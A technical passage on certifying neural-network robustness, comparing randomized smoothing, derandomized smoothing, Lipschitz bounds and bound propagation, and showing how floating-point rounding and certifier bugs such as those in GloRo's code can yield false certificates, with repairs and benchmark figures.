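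Cohen and colleagues' correction for certified accuracy assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply when runs reuse the same noise. The sum of the failure probabilities is still a valid upper bound on the chance that any run fails. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to combine two certifications. It lets the noise level vary between inputs, provided the level is constant within the certified region. Its guarantee holds even if the two certifications' failures are correlated, so both can use the same noise samples.

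If the noise is drawn fresh for each query, an attacker who submits the same borderline image 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. If stored noise is reused, resubmitting the image always gives the same result. But an attacker who learns the stored noise can search for an image on which those samples give a misleading vote, and α no longer limits the chance of success. Drawing the noise after the image arrives prevents this search.

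### Whether safety-critical systems need determinism

Brau and colleagues list the probabilistic guarantee as one of two drawbacks that "strongly hinder" the use of smoothing, the other being computation. In their comparison of defences, they give smoothing only a bracketed tick for certification. The case for determinism is strongest in systems that issue many certificates, because even rare failures add up. A false certificate is also more dangerous than a missing one, because a car can slow down or hand control to a person when a frame has no certificate, but it has no warning when a certificate is false.

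In randomized smoothing, the user chooses α, the maximum probability that a certificate is wrong. Voráček and Hein note that taking more samples or accepting a weaker certificate can bring the probability that a certificate holds arbitrarily close to one. Once α is far below the chance of a software bug or hardware fault, reducing it to zero would hardly make the system safer. Brau and colleagues' informal definition of certifiability also allows for a "prescribed confidence level".

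If a camera uses randomized smoothing to certify every frame at 30 frames per second, the usual failure probability of α = 0.001 per certificate would allow up to 2,600 false certificates a day, which is too many for a safety claim. The camera records about 946 million frames a year. Setting α to 10⁻¹² keeps the chance of even one false certificate in that year below 0.1%, but raises the number of unanimous votes needed to certify a radius of 1 with σ = 0.5 from 301 to 1,201.

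The camera can also run without a fixed end date. Voráček handles repeated checks of one input by giving the k-th check a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total failure probability, and these shares never add up to more than one. Applied to frames instead of checks, the same rule would keep the chance of any false certificate below 0.1% however long the camera runs. The billionth frame, which the camera would reach after a little more than a year, would need about 2,100 unanimous votes.

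Lowering the failure probability therefore increases computation much less than sampling does in the first place. Including the 100 copies used to choose the candidate class, an easy frame takes 401 passes at α = 0.001 and 1,301 at 10⁻¹². At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' GPU on ImageNet, keeping up with the camera would take about 13 GPUs in the first case and 43 in the second. A Lipschitz network needs one pass per frame, so for this camera the number of passes is a bigger obstacle to smoothing than the failure probability.

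Reusing noise across frames is riskier because consecutive frames look alike. If a car waits ten seconds in front of a borderline scene, fresh noise gives each of the 300 frames a separate chance of a false certificate. At α = 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 26%, but a controller that requires several certified frames in a row would usually ignore an isolated one. With reused noise, the same error would probably recur from frame to frame, so this requirement would offer little protection.

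Requiring deterministic guarantees can also mean fewer certificates. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing reaches 53.9% and LipNeXt 22.4%, a difference of 3,150 certificates per 10,000 images. At the usual α of 0.001, at most 10 of smoothing's certificates per 10,000 images are expected to be false. With α at one in ten million, that limit falls to 0.001. A small probability of failure is therefore a weak reason to reject smoothing if a system has enough compute for the passes. However, the usual α is suitable for research papers but not for a stream of safety decisions.

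### Smoothing without sampling

If the noise can take only a small number of values, a program can run the base classifier on the input with each one and count the votes exactly. This technique, called derandomized smoothing, gives a deterministic certificate. The program predicts with the same complete vote, so the certificate covers the classifier that actually runs.

Early versions dealt with attackers who replace part of the data. Suppose each of 32 votes is based on a four-pixel-wide strip of a 32-pixel-wide image, with strips wrapping around at the edge. A sticker five pixels wide can touch at most eight strips. Switching those eight votes from the leading class to a rival reduces the lead by 16, so a lead of 17 votes is safe. This check takes 32 passes.

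Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, extended the idea to the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. Their method replaces each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, with a coarser one. It picks a random threshold between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of noise and is at least 0.5 in the simplest version. A threshold below 1 splits the pixel range in two, and each value becomes the midpoint of its part. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, 0.1 becomes 0.2 and 0.9 becomes 0.7. If the threshold is 1 or more, every value becomes 0.5.

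If an attacker changes a value by d, the replacement changes only when the threshold falls between the old value and the new one, which has a probability of at most d/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all the pixels shows that a perturbation of ℓ1 size r changes the noisy image with a probability of at most r/(2λ). No class's vote share can change by more than that, so

certified radius = λ × (top share − runner-up's share).

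Adding the probabilities doesn't require the thresholds to be independent. The method therefore gives each pixel a fixed offset, chosen once, and adds one shared random number to all the offsets, wrapping around at 2λ. Image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so only 2λ × 255 values of the shared number give different results, and each takes one pass. With independent thresholds, the number of passes would be 2λ × 255 raised to the power of the number of pixel values in the image.

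This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary additive noise. Levine and Feizi give the example of a base classifier that checks whether the first of two coordinates exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both coordinates get the same noise, it cancels out of the comparison. The vote share is then 100% at (0.8, 0.2) and 0% at (0.6, 0.4), although the points are only 0.4 apart in the ℓ1 norm.

The difference between two shares is at most 1, so certifying a radius of r requires λ to be at least r, and therefore at least 510r passes. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, λ was about 6.06, and a certificate took about 3,090 passes. On CIFAR-10, this took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for a sampling method with 100,000 copies. At radius 4, the best certified accuracy was 36.5% with exact votes and 27.1% with sampling. Exact counts explain only part of this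 gain, because at high noise levels the base classifier also learned more easily from coarser pixel values than from pixels with added noise.

The guarantee is limited to the ℓ1 norm and to images with discrete pixel values. An ℓ1 radius of 4 covers changing four values by the full range or 1,020 values by one brightness level. But on CIFAR-10 it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.07, about half the usual test radius of 36/255, because a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 36/255 has an ℓ1 norm of about 7.8 when spread evenly over the image.

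For the ℓ2 norm, Levine and Feizi cite a deterministic method from 2020, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To keep that number small, the method applies smoothing only after the first layers, which it bounds by other means. Its developers doubted that it would scale to ImageNet. Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other norms. In 2024, Voráček still described Gaussian noise, which requires sampling, as the usual choice for the ℓ2 norm.

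### Inputs that nobody has certified yet

A global Lipschitz bound is proved once for all inputs, so a new image needs no new proof. The same is true of a new text in the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. But if the stored bound is wrong, many certificates can be false at once.

Bound propagation has to run again for each new region. One proof can cover every input in a large region, such as a range of flight situations for an aircraft controller, but for image classifiers the regions are usually small balls around individual images. Smoothing also has a global Lipschitz bound, but the vote share for a new image is unknown, so the program has to take a new vote.

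With any of the methods, a certificate with radius R also covers any input at distance d < R from the original, with a remaining radius of R − d. A program could in principle reuse one video frame's certificate for the next, but the frames are usually too far apart. If every value changes by a single brightness level, the ℓ2 distance is 0.22 for a CIFAR-sized frame and 1.52 for a 224 × 224 colour frame, which exceeds most of the radii these methods can certify.

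## Whether the guarantee holds in the running program

The theorems behind all three methods are about real numbers, which can have endless digits. Programs round these to floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Neural networks usually run in float32, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits, float16 keeps 11 and bfloat16 keeps 8.

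Rounding can erase a small number when a program adds it to a large one. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so if one class leads another by 0.02, adding 1,000,000 to that lead rounds to 1,000,000. Subtracting 1,000,000 again leaves a lead of 0.

Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. The certifier, the program that computes the certificate, rounds its calculations, so it can report too large a radius. The network also rounds, so its scores differ from the ones in the proof, which means that even a certifier that calculates exactly can issue false certificates.

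### Bounding the spectral norm from above

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by MᵀM, which turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current vector. It approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large.

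Gram iteration, a method from 2023, repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After n rounds, it computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the result and takes the square root n times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the original matrix's spectral norm from above.

For example, let M be the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), which doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second. Its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration from (1, 1) first gives √5/√2 = 1.581, because M turns (1, 1) into (2, 1). Multiplying (1, 1) by MᵀM gives (4, 1), which M turns into (8, 1), so the next estimate is √65/√17 = 1.955. Gram iteration starts with the Frobenius norm of M, which is √5 = 2.236. MᵀM has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) and a Frobenius norm of √17, so the next estimate is the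 square root of √17, or 2.031.

The table also gives the radius for a margin of 0.35 if this norm is the network's Lipschitz constant. The correct radius is 0.1237.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 0.1565 | 2.236 | 0.1107 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 0.1266 | 2.031 | 0.1219 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 0.1239 | 2.001 | 0.1237 |

Errors multiply across layers. If power iteration stops 1% short on each of 20 layers, the product of the estimates is 18% too low and every radius is 22% too large. A starting vector of (0, 1) would also keep the estimate at 1 and double the radius, although a random start is very unlikely to hit this case exactly.

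Gram iteration takes more computation than power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, one round takes a billion multiply-accumulates, compared with two million for a step of power iteration. Twelve rounds for each of the running example's three hidden layers take about as much computation as 12,000 forward passes. Spread over a million inputs, that is 0.012 of a pass per certificate. Power iteration is still good enough for training, as long as the final certificates use an upper bound.

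### A verified certifier and the flaws it exposed

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and calculates with exact fractions. They also found three flaws in the published code for GloRo, the Lipschitz method of Leino and colleagues.

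One flaw is in the power iteration that GloRo's code uses to estimate a layer's norm. After each step, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks at every step, and the estimated norm comes out too low.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without any robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two steps cancel out, so the network's true Lipschitz constant hardly changed, but the code's estimate of it became very small. GloRo calculated a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the network that Leino and colleagues trained for robustness. But attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images.

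Another flaw is in how GloRo's code handles ties. When it computes the runner-up class, it excludes every class tied for the top score instead of only the predicted class. If all the scores are equal, no class is left to compare against, and the code certifies the input at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary, and an attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The third flaw comes from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies every input.

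These flaws require unusual weights or a specially crafted input, so they cast little doubt on GloRo's published results. On an MNIST network trained normally with GloRo, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, and GloRo's code certified 95.76%. The flaws matter more to someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source and relies on GloRo's code to check it.

Computing the norms with exact fractions is slow, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network on a laptop. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds, including reading the scores and printing the result. Spread over a million inputs, the 19 hours adds about 0.07 seconds per certificate. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

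### Rounding inside the network

Murray tested whether that last assumption matters. A search found false certificates from the verified certifier on all three of its original networks. A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how fast the margin can shrink, but in these cases the slack was too small to absorb the network's rounding errors. The false certificates had radii of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual test radii, a separate search found no image that contradicted a test image's certificate.

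This agrees with Voráček and Hein, who expected rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small because the layers do not magnify them much. But an attacker who controls the weights can make the errors large. Murray added a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and chose output biases to subtract the effect. The two changes almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant, but float32 rounding loses much of the signal, as in the example with 0.02.

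The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 370 on CIFAR-10.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Two almost identical inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding errors separately. The certificate holds if, for every rival class,

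computed margin > K × ε + E₁ + E₂,

where K limits how fast that margin can change in real arithmetic and ε is the radius. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the input itself, and E₂ does the same for every other input within the radius. To find these bounds, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer stretches the error from earlier layers by slightly more than its spectral norm at most, and adds new error that grows with the size of its inputs and the number of terms in its sums. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

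Before deployment, a team can tighten these bounds by also running the network in float64 and measuring how far the float32 values are from the float64 ones. The table gives the certified accuracy with and without these measurements. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Radius | Real arithmetic | Float32 | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
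| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because the rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector. That length is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST with 62 classes. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

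Murray ran Gram iteration in float64 and added a bound on its rounding error, which cut the one-off work for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. Each certificate then took 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop, or 5 to 16 milliseconds with measurements. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the certifier itself is Python code that nobody has formally verified.

On the running example, the extra work per input is mainly computing the input's length. This takes 1,000 multiply-accumulates, so the total work per input stays very close to one forward pass. The rounding bounds also need the spectral norm of each |W|, which doubles the one-off work to the equivalent of about 24,000 forward passes. Measurements add a second forward pass in float64.

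### Lipschitz networks in low precision

At float16, Murray's method certified nothing on any of the networks. Its bounds become useless when the number of terms in a sum, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, reaches 1. For float16 this happens at 2,048 terms, fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The bounds assume that all rounding errors accumulate in the same direction, so this failure doesn't show that the networks are fragile at float16.

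Training in low precision is less of a problem, because the certificate depends only on the final weights and the arithmetic used for predictions. A team could train in bfloat16, as Hu and colleagues did for LipNeXt, and then run the network in float32, but it would have to bound the norms of the final weights rather than assume that each is exactly 1. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 64 large matrices after merging, and if rounding left each norm 0.3% too high, the product of the norms would be 1.21.

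Running such a network in bfloat16 is harder to justify, because the limit for that format is 256 terms and LipNeXt sums 4,096. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which reduces the error. Murray suggests covering this case in future work.

Even float32 could be too coarse at a width of 4,096. If the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 orthogonal matrix W all have the same magnitude, each is ±1/64, and |W|, the matrix of their absolute values, has a spectral norm of 64. For a CIFAR-10 image with a Euclidean length of 29, the bound on the rounding error from this single layer is about 0.46. A certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.20 in real arithmetic, so the error bound alone would rule out most certificates. Float64 would make the error negligible, but many GPUs run it much more slowly than float32. The largest hidden layers that Murray tested had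 1,024 units.

### Outward rounding in bound propagation

Suppose a bound-propagation program rounds every number to three decimal places. In exact arithmetic, the lower bound on the top class's score is 0.3006 + 0.3006 = 0.6012 and the rival's upper bound is 0.6014, so the correct result is "unknown". The program computes 0.301 + 0.301 = 0.602 for the top class and 0.601 for the rival, so it issues a certificate without a valid proof.

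With outward rounding, the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It then compares 0.600 with 0.602 and correctly returns "unknown". This rounding makes all intervals slightly wider, so the program misses some valid certificates.

False verdicts also occur in practice. Murray reports that Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that verifiers can certify inputs that sit almost exactly at the stated distance from a decision boundary, even though the running network changes its prediction within that distance. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier failed to detect. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Its results in the 2026 competition are therefore proofs about idealised networks.

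ERAN, a verification tool from ETH Zürich, does account for rounding. Its GPU version uses linear bounds and back-substitution, like CROWN. It rounds its own calculations outward and widens each product to allow for the network's rounding. Murray ran it on the five image networks, using ℓ∞ regions that fit inside the ℓ2 balls from the earlier table, which made verification easier.

ERAN's float32 mode also does its analysis in float32, which loosens the bounds a lot. Murray therefore built a modified version that does the analysis in float64 and accounts only for the network's float32 rounding. This version is too lenient to be sound because it doesn't fully account for rounding in additions. The last column gives the modified version's time per image on an A10 GPU.

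| Dataset | Real arithmetic | Float32, modified | Float32, original | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 90.5% | 92 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 0.02% | 204 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 0.02% | 172 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 142 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 547 ms |

In real arithmetic, ERAN certified more CIFAR-10 images than the Lipschitz method, but with float32 rounding it certified far fewer. ERAN widens the bounds on every product separately to allow for rounding, and these allowances build up during back-substitution, while the Lipschitz method subtracts a single total allowance from the margin. All five networks were trained for small Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz method, and networks trained for bound propagation might lose fewer certificates.

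Neither tool lost any certificates at float64, so users of bound propagation can avoid most of the loss by running the network itself in float64. At float16, even the modified ERAN certified nothing. Murray did not time ERAN without outward rounding, so the comparison measures lost certificates but not added time.

A program can make simple interval bounds sound with almost no extra computation. Before multiplying by |W|, it can widen each input's interval enough to cover the rounding in both the network and the certifier, so the total computation stays at about two forward passes. In float32, with 1,000 inputs and a radius of 2/255, this widens the first layer's intervals by about 1.5% for the brightest pixels and by less for darker ones.

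### False smoothing certificates and their repair

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate. A network run in float16 is a different base classifier, and the certificate covers the vote of whichever network runs. Live predictions must use the same arithmetic as the certification, because another GPU may add numbers in a different order and round differently.

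Randomized smoothing is vulnerable to rounding when it adds noise to the input. Voráček and Hein give the example of a base classifier that takes a single number x, computes (x − 210/255) + 210/255 and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. In real arithmetic, it always returns class 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it almost always does so for noisy copies of 210/255, because adding the noise to 210/255 rounds off some of the noise's last digits. It returns class 1 for only 46% of noisy copies of 0, because noise added to 0 keeps all its digits.

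With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certifies class 1 at the input 210/255 with a radius of 1.26. But at the input 0, which is 0.82 away and so inside that radius, the vote goes to class 0. The proof assumes that the noisy copies of nearby inputs largely overlap, so that no classifier can reliably tell them apart. But rounding leaves traces in the last digits that reveal which input a noisy copy came from.

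These traces add up over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Voráček and Hein merged the ten classes into two and built a classifier that exploits the traces. Its certified accuracy was 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial perturbation of size 1 or less. They warn that a company could use this trick to deceive a certification agency whose test images it knows. For ordinary networks, they found no substantial difference between standard and sound certificates.

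The repair rounds each value of the noisy image to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before passing it to the base classifier. Only a few thousand noise levels are then possible, and the program can calculate their probabilities to any required precision. To draw noise, it picks a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding level. Adding whole brightness levels involves no rounding, so it leaves no traces. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that even one noise value is wrong is less than 4 in a million.

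In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table gives the measured seconds per image on a V100 GPU.

| Dataset | Copies | Standard | Repaired, reused noise | Repaired, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

With reused noise, the repair adds less than 1% to the running time, plus a few minutes to calculate the probabilities once. But the program got these times by applying each batch of noise to the whole test set before drawing the next, which isn't possible when images arrive one at a time. Loading stored noise separately for each image took 10.47 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 12.36 seconds on ImageNet, which is 7% and 43% longer than the standard procedure.

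Fresh noise protects against attackers who learn the stored noise, but it makes a certificate take 3.2 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 15 times as long on ImageNet. Voráček and Hein attribute the slowdown to the implementation, so faster code could probably reduce it. The extra time also doesn't depend on the base classifier. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.22 milliseconds per copy, which would add only about 18% to the time per copy for the much larger denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues.
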